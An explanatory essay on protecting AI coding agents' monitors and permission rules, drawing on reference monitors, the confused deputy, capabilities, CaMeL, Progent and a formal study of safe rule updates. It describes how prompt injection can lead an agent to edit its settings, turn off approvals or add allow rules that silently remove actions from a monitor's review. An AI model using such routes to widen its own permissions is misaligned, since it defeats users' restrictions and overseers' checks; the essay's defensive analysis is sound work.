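Computer security researchers have studied this problem since at least the early 1970s. Their work supports the view that a guard can use rules someone else wrote, but only if the program it guards cannot loosen them, either directly or by getting another program to do it. Otherwise the guard restrains only programs that leave the rules alone.

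### The reference monitor

The US Air Force wanted to keep secret and unclassified files on the same computers and let users with different clearances write programs there. Anderson (1972) concluded in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* that defences against outsiders were largely adequate, but that the problem of malicious users who already had access to the system was unsolved. Such a user might alter the operating system to suspend its security controls, or look for the file that lists the authorised users. The danger grows with the user's freedom to write programs. A coding agent that follows planted instructions is in a similar position, because it already works under someone's account and can write and run almost any program.

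Anderson proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that compares each attempt to use data, a device or another program with what the user is authorised to do. It has to meet three requirements:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It checks every access, including those by the operating system itself.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test, so that they can be sure it is correct.

*Access Control Fundamentals*, a textbook chapter, separates the protection system, which defines the rules, from the reference monitor, which enforces them. It is therefore normal for a guard to read its rules from elsewhere, and its safety depends on who can change them. Anderson classed the programs that change and maintain authorisations as security-sensitive parts of a system, and expected them to sit in the kernel, the protected core that contains the reference monitor, because authorisations would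 change often.

The Burroughs 6700 computer used descriptors, records that determine what parts of memory a program can reach, but it left some of them where users' programs could access them. Anderson warned that this made it very hard to be sure nobody had altered them. An agent's settings file in the user's home folder has the same weakness unless the harness or a sandbox protects it.

### The three forms of inheritance against Anderson's requirements

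| Form | Checks every access? | Safe from tampering? |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited coverage | No. The monitor never receives what the settings allow. | Only if the agent cannot add allow rules |
| Inherited criteria | Yes, if the monitor reviews every action | Only if the agent cannot add rules that the monitor counts as authorisation |
| Shared access | Yes, until someone changes or stops the monitor | No |

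A vendor could reply that the harness and the monitor should count as one guard, since the harness checks every tool call against its rules and sends some to the monitor for a second check. This is a reasonable defence of inherited coverage, but it works only if the settings are safe from tampering. The combined guard meets that condition if an administrator has fixed the allow list in managed settings, even when the monitor skips `npm test`, but not if the agent can edit the list.

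The defence also covers only the tool call. Anderson wanted a check on every reference a program makes while it runs, and in today's products only the sandbox comes close to that.

No monitor built on a language model meets the requirement that a monitor be small enough to validate, whatever permission settings it inherits. Anderson thought operating systems of more than 100,000 instructions were too large to validate, and nobody can prove that a language model will judge every command correctly. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that deterministic code outside the model has to make the final authorisation decision.

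That code can be small. *Agenra* (2026) describes a core written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The core checks each of the agent's calls against the state of the task, under rules that tool responses cannot rewrite, and its developers proved properties of its functions in advance. The system still depends on its reviewers' judgment, because the core can confirm that an approval exists and use it up but cannot check whether the reviewer was right to give it.

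Anderson was writing about determined attackers and classified files. For someone who mainly wants fewer accidents, a monitor that catches most bad commands is worth having even if nobody can verify it. It is a poor choice as the only protection for its own settings, because missing one bad change to them can exempt later actions from review.

### Complete mediation and fail-safe defaults

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles based on experience with early shared systems. One of them, complete mediation, requires a system to check every access to every object for authority, which is close to Anderson's requirement. It applies during startup, recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation. Claude Code broke this principle at startup when it acted on a project's settings before the user had accepted the trust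 prompt.

Saltzer and Schroeder were also sceptical of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since then. A saved allow rule is a remembered result with no expiry date, whereas the network approvals that Claude Code reuses do expire.

Under fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless a rule grants it. This makes mistakes easier to discover. A user soon complains if the designers forget to permit something harmless, but if they forget to forbid something harmful, it works and possibly nobody notices. An agent's allow list follows the principle as long as everything else needs approval. Auto mode's list of broad rules to suspend does not follow it, because a broad rule that Anthropic didn't anticipate stays in force. Turning on `classifyAllShell` corrects this for shell commands.

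Separation of privilege, another of the eight principles, holds that a lock with two keys is safer than a lock with one, provided different people or programs hold the keys. Under inherited coverage, a harness and an external monitor don't act as two keys for an action that matches an allow rule, because that single rule satisfies the harness and also keeps the monitor from checking the action.

Complete mediation has had less influence than its place in the theory suggests. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, observes that least privilege, giving each program only the access it needs, became standard practice, while complete mediation and simplicity "failed to thrive". Vendors that exempt routine actions from checks are following a long tradition. Their checks are also slower, because a language model takes seconds while a memory check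 takes a tiny fraction of a second.

### Who may change the rules

Two systems that enforce the same access rules can differ in who can change them. Saltzer and Schroeder call a control discretionary when the creator of an object can change who has access to it. Under nondiscretionary control, now usually called mandatory access control, only an administrator can change the rules.

Most agent settings are discretionary, which makes sense for users who know their own projects. But the agent normally runs under the user's account, so the operating system treats an edit by the agent as an edit by the user. The agent can therefore change anything the user can, unless the harness or a sandbox restricts it. Managed settings put the rules under an administrator's control instead, so an employee with a good reason to exempt a command has to ask and may have to wait.

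According to Saltzer and Schroeder, finding out whether a user called O'Hara could ever read a file requires checking whether O'Hara has access now, can change the file's access list, can change who may edit that list, and so on. Under some rules for changing permissions, no general method can determine whether a user could ever gain access. For an agent, the same check includes whether the allow list covers a command, whether the agent can edit that list or the rule that protects it, and whether the agent can start a program that could do either.

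A deny rule that forbids edits to the settings file, but is stored in that file, protects it only against the ways of editing that the rule covers. Anyone who finds another way to write to the file can delete the rule. Saltzer and Schroeder describe an alternative, hierarchical control, in which a higher authorisation controls each record of who may do what. An administrator's settings work this way when they determine what a user's file may contain.

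### The confused deputy

Even if the agent can't edit the rules itself, it may be able to get a more trusted program to edit them. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) named this problem and illustrated it with what Hardy calls a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive optional debugging output. Tymshare also wanted statistics on which language features people used, so it had the compiler record them in a file called STAT in SYSX. To allow this, Tymshare gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to files in its own directory.

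The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL. A customer learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system in a request to open the file for writing. The operating system allowed the request because the compiler had its licence, and the compiler overwrote the billing records with debugging output.

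Hardy goes through the obvious repairs and finds something wrong with each:

- The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere.
- It could refuse any file in SYSX, but some people had legitimate access to that directory, and the directory's name didn't exist when the programmers wrote this code.
- It could refuse BILL by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

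The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until Tymshare added the licence. Finding the problem in advance would have required examining every place where the compiler wrote a file.

The compiler had authority from Tymshare to write statistics and authority from the customer to write debugging output, but it had no way to tell the operating system which to apply. Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats" between two authorities. But some programs soon turned out to need more than two, and some kinds of authority did not involve files.

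A harness that can write settings is in much the same position as the compiler:

| At Tymshare | In a coding agent |
|---|---|
| The compiler | The harness, which carries out file edits |
| The licence to write in SYSX | The user's access to the settings folder |
| The statistics file | A rule that the user asked the harness to save |
| The output file that a customer named | A file that the agent asked to edit, perhaps because of planted text |
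| The billing file | The settings file |

The harness writes to the settings on the user's behalf when the user clicks "don't ask again". If a hidden instruction on a web page leads the agent to request an edit to the settings, the harness may be writing on behalf of the page's author. The operating system cannot tell the two writes apart, because the same program is writing to the same file under the same account. In the GitHub Copilot flaw that Rehberger found, an instruction of this kind turned off user approval.

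Roo Code's developers ran into the problem with Hardy's third repair when their protection for VS Code's settings missed the workspace files.

The agent's case is worse than that of Hardy's compiler, which did what its programmers intended, because a language model can be persuaded to do otherwise. A monitor that inherits its criteria can also become a confused deputy, because it approves actions on the user's authority without any record of who wrote the rule it relies on.

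### Capabilities

Hardy's preferred solution, capabilities, was already about twenty years old. In *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations*, Dennis and Van Horn (1966) described a system in which each computation holds a list of capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference that names a resource and grants a right to use it. A file path only names a file, so the operating system must decide separately whether the program may open it.

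In a capability system, Tymshare would have given the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and each customer would have supplied another for the file that should receive the debugging output. A customer with no right to write to the billing file would have had no capability to supply for that file, and knowing its name would not have helped. The compiler would not have needed to compare file names.

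Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, use the term ambient authority for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. A Unix program uses ambient authority when it opens a file by name, because it presents no particular credential and the request either succeeds or fails. Agents on ordinary computers also use ambient authority.

A harness built on capabilities could give the agent's editing tool a reference to the project's source folder and give only the approval dialog a reference to the settings file. Planted text could still lead the model to request a change to the settings, but the editing tool could not make it. This protection would not require anyone to maintain a complete list of sensitive paths.

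This arrangement is strong because a program can acquire a capability in only a few ways. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) lists four. A program may have the capability from the start, create the resource itself, receive the capability from the program's creator, or get it in a message from another program that holds both the capability and a reference to the recipient. If the agent has no connection to the settings, even through other programs, it cannot create one itself.

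### Passing on less authority than one holds

Capabilities also let their holder hand over only part of its authority, which security researchers call attenuation. Miller illustrates it with a pattern that Redell published in 1974. Alice has access to Carol and wants Bob to have it for a while. She gives Bob an intermediary that forwards his messages to Carol only while a switch is on, and she keeps the switch. Other intermediaries forward only certain kinds of message.

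A harness could treat a push to GitHub in this way. It holds the user's full access to the repository but gives the agent an intermediary that pushes only to the branch `fix-tests`. The agent can put a second intermediary in front of the first and hand that to a subagent. If the intermediaries let through the sets of requests *F*₁ and *F*₂, the subagent can do only what both permit:

**Subagent's authority = *F*₁ ∩ *F*₂, which is never larger than *F*₁**

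Adding layers can shrink the set of permitted actions or leave it unchanged. Even a hijacked agent cannot let its subagent push to the main branch, because the first intermediary would still refuse the push.

The same reasoning applies to a monitor's rules. Suppose the monitor denies an action if at least one check refuses it. If the agent can only add refusals, every action denied at the start stays denied. An agent under an attacker's control might block its own useful work, but it could not do anything the rules originally prohibited. If the agent can also remove refusals, it can take any denied action by first deleting the rules that forbid it. A monitored program should therefore be able to narrow what its monitor permits but never widen it.

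Claude Code already follows this principle in part when it holds back a downloaded project's allow rules but not its deny rules.

Researchers have begun to build the same asymmetry into systems for language-model agents. In *DelegateGuard* (2026), a reference monitor creates a root capability from the user's task. An agent can delegate a capability only if its own is still active and the new one grants less authority. Revoking a capability also revokes every capability derived from it. The monitor refuses a request if the capability is unknown or revoked, if the wrong agent presents it, or if the purpose or operation lies outside the grant.

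*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) formally models what it calls a capability monitor, which holds a set *C* of tools. The monitor allows a request for a tool only if the tool is in *C* and the arguments meet that tool's conditions. Trusted input can add tools to *C*. When the agent reads untrusted content, the monitor removes certain tools from *C*. For example, a coding agent could lose the ability to push code after reading a stranger's web page.

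### Objections to capabilities

Capabilities do not stop an agent from misusing authority it properly holds. If an agent needs to edit source files, a capability for the source folder also lets it delete them or add a security flaw. Attenuation can reduce the damage, for example by limiting the agent to one folder, but someone still has to judge whether a permitted edit is a good idea. Capabilities therefore work best alongside a monitor that reads the session and can make that judgment.

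A permission can also allow more than it appears to. Miller distinguishes permission, which covers what a program may access directly, from authority, which includes everything it can cause through other programs. In the Kiro flaw, the editor ran a file that the agent had permission to write. This gave the agent the authority to run code, which a list of its permissions would not have shown.

Miller and colleagues argue that Alice can cut off Bob's access to Carol if she gives him a reference to an intermediary like Redell's, which she can later stop from forwarding. They are replying to critics who have long claimed that nobody can take a capability back once a program holds it. They concede that this is literally true, since Bob keeps his reference to the intermediary, but the intermediary no longer forwards anything. Anyone he has passed that reference to loses access as well. Alice has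 to set this up before she grants access, and it works only if Carol doesn't give Bob a direct reference to herself.

The intermediaries also make it harder to see who has access to what. Miller discusses a proposal to give a security officer a list of everyone with permission to access Carol. Bob would not be on it, because his permission is for the intermediary. A flat allow list is easier to inspect, since a Claude Code user can see all the permission rules with one command.

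Another objection is that capabilities spread without control. Boebert argued in 1984 that someone with a low security clearance could store a capability in an ordinary memory segment, and someone with a high clearance could then read it and use it to leak secrets to lower clearance levels. Miller and colleagues answer that this works only if the system cannot distinguish capabilities from data. Most capability systems keep them separate, so permission to read a segment's data does not include permission to take capabilities out of it.

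Agents' settings files don't keep permissions apart from data. An allow rule is a line of text, so a program that can write to the right file can create one. In a system that kept the two apart, an agent could write the same line anywhere without gaining any rights.

Jerry Leichter, quoted by Frantz (2015) on a cryptography mailing list, praised *Capability Myths Demolished* but complained that it answers criticism by pointing to an extension of the model and a new implementation. In the same discussion, Gutmann (2015) objected that carefully chosen examples and theoretical solutions don't have to work in practice. The paper names working systems, including KeyKOS and EROS, so it shows that revocation and confinement are possible, but it offers much less evidence that ordinary developers would find them easy to use.

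Hardy reports that capability systems were usually smaller than their conventional equivalents because capabilities replaced many special-purpose mechanisms. (Hardy worked for Key Logic, the company behind KeyKOS.) But Hardy warns that systems that added capabilities to traditional mechanisms sometimes got the disadvantages of both. Coding agents run on operating systems that already use accounts and file permissions, so developers who add capabilities can hardly avoid combining the two.

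### CaMeL applies these ideas to language models

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) in 2025. It aims to limit what prompt injection can do even when a model follows the injected instructions. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works with an example in which a user asks an agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting.

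1. A privileged model reads the user's request but not the channel. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that reads the messages, extracts Bob's address and sends the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs this program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from the messages, the interpreter passes them to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value, such as an address.
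4. The interpreter tags each value with where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies security policies to the arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

Suppose one of the messages contains a hidden instruction to send the company's files to a stranger. The privileged model never reads the message, so the instruction doesn't add a step to the program. The instruction might still cause the quarantined model to return the wrong address, but a policy that forbids sending messages to addresses from untrusted sources would then stop the call.

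CaMeL's "capabilities" are tags on data, unlike Dennis and Van Horn's, which are references. But text the agent reads while working cannot rewrite CaMeL's plan or policies, which is the property that matters for a guard. A hidden instruction to change the permission settings would not add that step to a plan made for another task.

Most of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark that combines prompt injection attacks with tasks such as sending messages. According to the summary in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL eliminated nearly all attacks with comparable performance on the tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, later ran an adapted version of CaMeL's released code on the full benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but when there was no attack, CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks (30%), while SecureClaw completed 59 (61%).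 The size of the gap is uncertain because the adaptation may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage and the comparison comes from a competitor.

CaMeL also uses more computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured token use, the amount of text that models read and write, with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. For the median task, CaMeL needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an agent with no defence, the largest increase of any defence in the comparison.

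Coding would probably be a harder setting. To fix a failing test, an agent has to read the error, look through the code and decide what to change, and much of this depends on text that the privileged model isn't supposed to see. CaMeL's program can branch on what it finds, but only in ways that model planned beforehand.

### Successors in 2026

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The privileged model writes the whole plan, including its branches, before a quarantined model processes any screenshot.

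Nikolaou and colleagues address a different limitation. CaMeL checks its policies one tool call at a time, so a plan that lacks a required approval may run for a long time before it fails. Their system, CaMeLoT, turns the plan into a model of all the paths it could take and checks them before anything runs. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT describes that path to the privileged model, which can repair the plan. The method simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects safe plans.

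*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that CaMeL's guarantee doesn't necessarily hold when several agents work together, even if each runs CaMeL. One agent may treat a piece of text as untrusted data, then include it in its instructions to another agent without a record of where it came from. The second agent takes those instructions as coming from its user. The paper's extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels.

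In their benchmark, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran it separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. Running CaMeL separately already stopped nearly all of these attacks. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, though the loss was modest with the strongest models.

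## Which changes to permission rules are safe to accept?

If a monitored program may narrow its monitor's rules but never widen them, the system has to tell narrowing from widening. It can't do this just by checking whether a rule was added or deleted, because either change can widen permissions. In *When Answering Is Administering*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) worked out mathematically which changes a system can accept from someone it only partly trusts.

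Parties other than the user, such as a security plugin, a company's approval service or a phone app, can answer an agent's permission prompts. In some of the systems studied, a party trusted only to answer prompts could also change the stored rules. Refusing every change from these parties would solve the problem, but would also break the "always allow" answers that spare users repeated prompts.

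### Denied sets and readers

The theory needs four terms:

- A policy *R* is the collection of rules in force. Each rule combines a behaviour (allow, ask or deny) with a pattern that matches certain actions.
- An update *u* is a change to the rules. It turns the policy *R* into a new policy, *u*(*R*).
- A reader is any check that consults the rules and refuses some actions. The harness's permission check is one reader, and a sandbox that builds its limits from the same rules is another.
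- The denied set *M*(*R*) contains every action that at least one reader refuses under *R*, together with the name of that reader. If two readers refuse an action and one of them stops, the denied set shrinks.

Ask rules add nothing to the denied set, because the party answering the prompts could approve those actions anyway.

Fei and colleagues call a system safe if nothing that the user's original policy *R*₀ denies ever becomes permitted, however many updates the system accepts. In symbols, every policy *R* that the system can reach must satisfy:

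***M*(*R*) ⊇ *M*(*R*₀)**

The symbol ⊇ means that the set on the left contains everything in the set on the right.

It matters which components read the permission rules, because the same change can be harmless in one and widen access in another. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* explains that Claude Code sets its sandbox's limits using both the sandbox settings and the permission rules. Suppose a user has turned on the sandbox and written two deny rules. One stops the agent from reading `.env`, a file that often contains passwords, and the other blocks `git push`. An update then adds an allow rule for fetching pages from `docs.example.com`. The table assumes that nobody approves exceptions to the sandbox's limits.

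| Reader | What it refuses before the update | What it refuses afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Permission check | Reading `.env`, running `git push` | The same |
| Sandbox's file limits | Reading `.env` | The same |
| Sandbox's network limits | All unlisted hosts, including `docs.example.com` | All unlisted hosts, but no longer `docs.example.com` |

Both deny rules are still in place, but less is denied, because commands in the sandbox can now connect to `docs.example.com`. In the permission check, a deny rule overrides any allow rule, so adding allow rules never reduces what the check blocks. But the network limits block everything by default, and each allow rule adds an exception.

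An allow rule that looks broader can loosen the sandbox less than a narrower one. According to Anthropic, a rule that allows a specific domain adds it to the sandbox's list of allowed domains, but a general rule that allows all web fetches adds nothing to that list.

Three of the ten systems that Fei and colleagues studied, including Codex, have a second reader of this kind.

### When the system does not record who wrote each rule

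Claude Code stores each rule as a line of text with no author. For a system like this, Fei and colleagues prove that accepting updates is safe if and only if every accepted update satisfies:

***M*(*u*(*R*)) ⊇ *M*(*R*)**

In other words, the system may accept an update only if every reader still refuses everything it refused before.

This condition is sufficient because no accepted update removes anything from the denied set, and refused updates change nothing. The denied set therefore still contains everything in the user's original set, however long the session lasts.

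The other half of the proof shows that no looser condition would work. Suppose the system accepts an update that permits an action the current rules deny. If a plugin wrote the deny rule, the user has lost nothing. But the user might have started with the same rules, including that one. The system receives the same rules and the same update in both cases, so it has to make the same decision. If it accepts the update, the user in the second case loses a restriction.

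This argument depends only on what the readers refuse, so it applies to any rule format and any order of evaluation. It also means, inconveniently, that a plugin cannot remove a deny rule it added. If a plugin denies `npm publish` during a release freeze, for example, the user has to remove the rule when the freeze ends.

A system that examines only the update must refuse every deletion of a deny rule, since any deny rule matters in some policy. If the system also reads the current rules, it can accept some deletions, such as removing a deny rule for `git push --force` when another rule denies every `git push`.

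But it can be hard to tell whether the remaining rules cover a deleted one. Fei and colleagues show that the problem is easy when patterns use only one kind of wildcard. With two or more kinds it is coNP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Claude Code's command rules use one kind, but its file path rules use three. A system can use a simpler test for paths if refusing some harmless deletions is acceptable.

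The system also has to consider which settings files later sessions will load. A deny rule that lasts for one session cannot replace a saved rule, because the session rule will disappear first.

### When the system records authors

If every rule is labeled with its author's name, the plugin can end its own release freeze. The system can accept an update from the plugin as long as every other author's rules still deny everything they denied before.

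Fei and colleagues show that the system can guarantee this by checking only the labels. It accepts an update if the update deletes or replaces only rules with the sender's own label. Everyone else's deny rules then stay in place, and where deny rules always take precedence, they continue to block the same actions. The plugin can still delete its own rules to lift any restriction that it alone imposed.

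If the user had also written a deny rule for `npm publish`, that rule would remain when the plugin deleted its own, and the command would stay blocked. Without labels, the two rules would look identical, and a system cleaning up after the plugin could delete the user's rule by mistake.

The label check doesn't compare patterns. This avoids the hard wildcard problem, but it also means the check rejects some harmless changes, such as deleting another author's redundant rule.

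Fei and colleagues prove that it is unsafe to judge each update by its effect instead, accepting it if the newly permitted actions were ones that only the sender's rules denied. Once a party has copied a user's rule, the original looks redundant, and a series of updates that each pass this test can remove the restriction.

Labels protect an author's rules only from authors who have a different label. If the user has one label and all plugins share another, the user's rules are safe, but one plugin could remove the deny rules that a security plugin had added.

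Labels also don't help with the sandbox's network limits, because an added allow rule opens a host no matter who wrote it. The system has to refuse such additions or take the list of hosts from a source the answering parties cannot change, such as managed settings.

### When it is safe to save an "always allow" answer

An "always allow" answer can widen permissions even if whoever gives it never asks to change the rules, because many systems save a rule that covers more than the approved command. For example, a user or plugin might approve `npm test`, and the system might save a rule allowing every command that starts with `npm`. If the user has a deny rule for `npm publish`, whether that command runs depends on which rule takes precedence.

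Fei and colleagues give each rule a rank. The highest-ranked matching rule decides, and a deny rule wins a tie. They prove that saving answers is safe for the permission check, whatever deny rules the user has written, if and only if the system meets at least one of two conditions:

- **The saved rule never ranks above any deny rule.**
- **The saved rule covers only the exact action that someone approved.**

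Either condition protects the deny rule for `npm publish`. Under the first, the deny rule takes precedence over the saved rule, and under the second, the saved rule matches only `npm test`. If a system meets neither condition, the saved rule can cover a denied action and override the rule that denies it.

Claude Code's permission check meets the first condition however broad the saved rule is, because its deny rules always take precedence. A system that applies the last matching rule usually has to meet the second condition, because saved answers come after the user's own rules and can override them.

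The simulation results matched the theorem. Fei and colleagues ran 5,000 random sequences of answers for each way of combining rules and counted the sequences in which the user lost a restriction.

| How rules combine | Saved rule covers the command's first word | Saved rule covers only the approved command | Saved rule covers the first word but ranks low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny rules always win | 0 | 0 | 0 |
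| The last matching rule wins | 2,567 | 0 | 0 |
| The highest priority wins | 2,591 | 0 | 0 |

All 12,096 combinations were also checked in a small model. Restrictions were lost in 8,946 of them, exactly the ones the theorem classifies as unsafe.

The theorem covers only the permission check, so anything else that reads the rules needs its own check. In Codex, for example, a saved answer cannot override a rule that forbids a command, but it can let an approved command run outside the sandbox.

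### A monitor is another reader

Fei and colleagues do not apply their theory to monitors, so what follows is an inference from their definitions. A monitor that skips whatever the settings allow depends on the same rules as the permission check and the sandbox, so it is another reader of those rules. Like the sandbox's network limits, it treats every allow rule as an exception.

In the example with two deny rules, Claude Code's auto mode would normally send a fetch from `docs.example.com` to the monitor. After the update, the fetch matches an allow rule and runs without review. Anthropic's list of the kinds of allow rule that auto mode suspends does not include rules for web fetches. The agent still cannot read `.env` or run `git push`, but the monitor now reviews fewer of its actions.

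Let *V*(*R*) be the set of actions that the monitor reviews under the policy *R*. If an update adds an allow rule that takes effect, then:

***V*(*u*(*R*)) = *V*(*R*) minus the actions that the new rule allows**

Protecting deny rules is therefore not enough when a monitor inherits its coverage from the agent's permission settings, because updates could keep every deny rule and still gradually shrink that coverage until the monitor has nothing left to check.

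Fei and colleagues have a stricter condition that comes close to what such a monitor needs. They designed it to stop updates from removing prompts that a user would otherwise see in later sessions. It ranks an action's possible outcomes from least to most strict as allow, prompt and deny, and permits an update only if no action moves to a less strict outcome. If the monitor's review replaced the prompt, the condition would forbid any update that allows a previously reviewed action without review.

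The proof should carry over because it requires the rules to determine the outcome for each action, and under inherited coverage they determine whether the monitor reviews the action. The monitor's verdict may vary between runs, but this does not affect which actions it receives.

This condition would be demanding in practice, because a plugin could no longer save an allow rule for any action that the monitor would have reviewed. Even a one-session rule would remove matching actions from review until the session ended. The user could still save such a rule, but the system would need to record who saved each rule to distinguish the user's rules from the plugin's.

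### Thirteen permission designs

To test the theory on real software, Fei and colleagues read the source code of fourteen agent systems. Five let only the user answer prompts. From the other nine, they took the designs in which another party can change something that later permission decisions depend on. They also included Progent, a research system, for a total of thirteen designs in ten systems.

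They predicted whether each of thirteen designs would preserve the user's restrictions, based on what the other party may change, how each reader combines matching rules, and whether the system records who wrote each rule. All the predictions were correct. Five designs preserved the restrictions, seven did not, and Codex's saved answers were safe for the permission check but not for the sandbox.

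| Safe design | Why the user's restrictions survive |
|---|---|
| Managed settings in Claude Code | Answering parties cannot change them. |
| An unused session-only mode in Claude Code | It accepts only additions that end with the session, and the sandbox ignores these. |
| Extension rules in Gemini CLI | Extensions can add restrictions but not permissions. |
| Automatic updates in Progent | A solver confirms that each one only narrows the policy. |
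| Saved answers in VS Code's Copilot agent | Deny rules take effect before any allow rule. |

Fei and colleagues ran nine of the designs, each on two releases, and checked the other four against source code or a policy model. They wrote down five of the predictions before running the software, so these are the strongest evidence. For Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, they also predicted the exact priority a user's deny rule needs to stay in force despite a saved answer, and the behaviour changed at that priority. An administrator's deny rule stayed in force in every Gemini CLI run.

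The results suggest that designers can assess a permission system from a few facts about it, without first finding an attack. They do not show how common unsafe designs are, because Fei and colleagues chose designs that let another party change something.

Opencode, an open-source coding agent in the study, has since adopted a safe way of saving answers in its development version.

### Why Gemini CLI's extension rules are safe

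A Gemini CLI extension can add deny rules and rules that require the user's approval. According to Google's *Extension reference*, the program ignores any allow rule in an extension and any setting that would turn on automatic approval of all tools.

Google also ranks extension rules below those of users and administrators, so an extension's request for approval cannot override a user's outright refusal.

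Gemini CLI also labels each extension rule with the extension's name. In one test, an extension and the user both denied `git log`, and the extension also denied `git status`. When Fei and colleagues disabled the extension, its two deny rules disappeared and the user's rule stayed.

### Why Progent is safe

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets permissions change during a task. It sits between an agent and its tools and blocks any call that the current policy does not explicitly allow. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes updates as the agent learns more.

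In one example, the agent has to post a summary to the user's account on Slack, a messaging service. Once the agent finds that the account name is `alice`, the model proposes a policy that allows messages only to `alice`. This narrows the agent's permissions, so Progent applies it automatically. If a hidden instruction in an email then causes the model to propose permission to send email, Progent detects that this would expand the agent's permissions and requires approval.

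Ordinary software makes this distinction. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that the policy *P* allows, a new policy *P*′ is a narrowing when:

***A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)**

Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, to look for a call that *P*′ allows and *P* does not. If no such call exists, the update is a narrowing. Because Progent blocks everything it does not allow, a smaller allowed set means a larger denied set. Progent therefore tests the same condition that Fei and colleagues derive for systems without author records.

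Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement. Between approved expansions, the set of allowed calls can only shrink or stay the same, even if an attacker controls the model that proposes the updates.

On AgentDojo, 39.9% of prompt injection attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. But these tests used a setting that approved every expansion automatically, so they don't measure how much the narrowing check contributes. The initial policy alone cut the rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded.

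Only 6% of the proposed updates on AgentDojo were expansions, so a user would have had few to approve. But the benchmark covers banking, messaging, travel and office work, and a coding agent may need new permissions more often. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a user can approve an expansion by mistake, and that Progent cannot stop an attack that uses only calls the task requires.

### The proposed repair

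Fei and colleagues propose a single check on every update before the system applies or saves it. For Claude Code, the check refuses any update from an answering party that deletes or replaces deny rules, or that adds allow rules the sandbox reads. The system could instead keep those allow rules for the current session only, because the sandbox does not read session rules. Other allow rules can go through, so most "always allow" answers still work.

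If the check rejects an update, it rejects the whole answer that came with it. Otherwise the system would act on the approval without the update, which is not what the party approved.

Fei and colleagues added the check to their own copies of two Claude Code releases. The user's rules and the sandbox's limits held in all 42 test runs, and legitimate updates still worked.

They also compared seven versions of the check in 20,000 simulated runs, in which three parties sent random updates and could work together against the user. The four versions that followed the theory preserved every restriction. A version that protected only deny rules lost a sandbox restriction in more than a third of the runs, and Claude Code's existing behaviour lost a restriction in more than half. Those rates depend on how the simulation generated its updates, so they are weak evidence of how often real users lose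 restrictions. But they show that protecting only deny rules is not enough when a sandbox also reads the allow rules.

All the versions took at most 1.2 milliseconds per decision, which is negligible beside a monitor's review.

The repair would disrupt very few existing plugins. Fei and colleagues examined 2,227 plugins from Anthropic's community marketplace:

| What the plugin contains | Plugins | Share |
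|---|---|---|
| Any hook | 714 | 32.1% |
| A hook that can answer a permission prompt | 253 | 11.4% |
| Code that sends rule or mode updates | 2 | 0.1% |

Both plugins in the last row would keep working, because in the tests they sent only session-scoped changes that the repair accepts. Preventing plugins from answering any prompts would affect far more of them, including security tools. The survey does not cover private plugins or tools distributed elsewhere.

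Until vendors adopt such a check, Fei and colleagues recommend keeping important deny rules in managed settings or in a settings file named on the command line, since updates from an answering party can't change either. They also recommend using managed settings to fix which hosts the sandbox may contact.

### What the proofs assume

The proofs assume that every change to the rules goes through the check. If an agent can edit the settings file directly, as in several of the flaws that vendors have fixed, the change bypasses the check. The parties identified by the author labels must also be unable to change them, or a plugin could relabel the user's rules as its own. Fei and colleagues trust the harness, the operating system and the administrator, so the results offer no protection if an attacker controls one of them.

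Their repair covers only updates that come with an answer to a prompt, not other files that affect later decisions, such as hook configurations, settings for outside tool servers and project instructions. They tested it on Linux and left the macOS sandbox for future work.

The theory takes the user's original rules as given. If those rules are too loose, a safe system will still preserve them, and many users have already saved very broad rules.

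Fei and colleagues exclude prompt injection that steers the agent's own tool calls from their threat model, reasoning that the user's rules already determine which of those calls may run. The repair would not stop a hijacked agent that stays within broad rules, because that agent never has to change a rule.

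## How can a monitor be given rules that the agent cannot change?

To be independent of the agent's permission settings, a monitor needs its own rules about what to review and a place to store them where the agent cannot write. Most available designs provide only one of the two, so a good setup usually combines several of them.

### Requiring two policies to agree

The simplest remedy for inherited coverage is to give the monitor its own list of actions that need no review. An action then runs unreviewed only if both the agent's settings and the monitor's list allow it.

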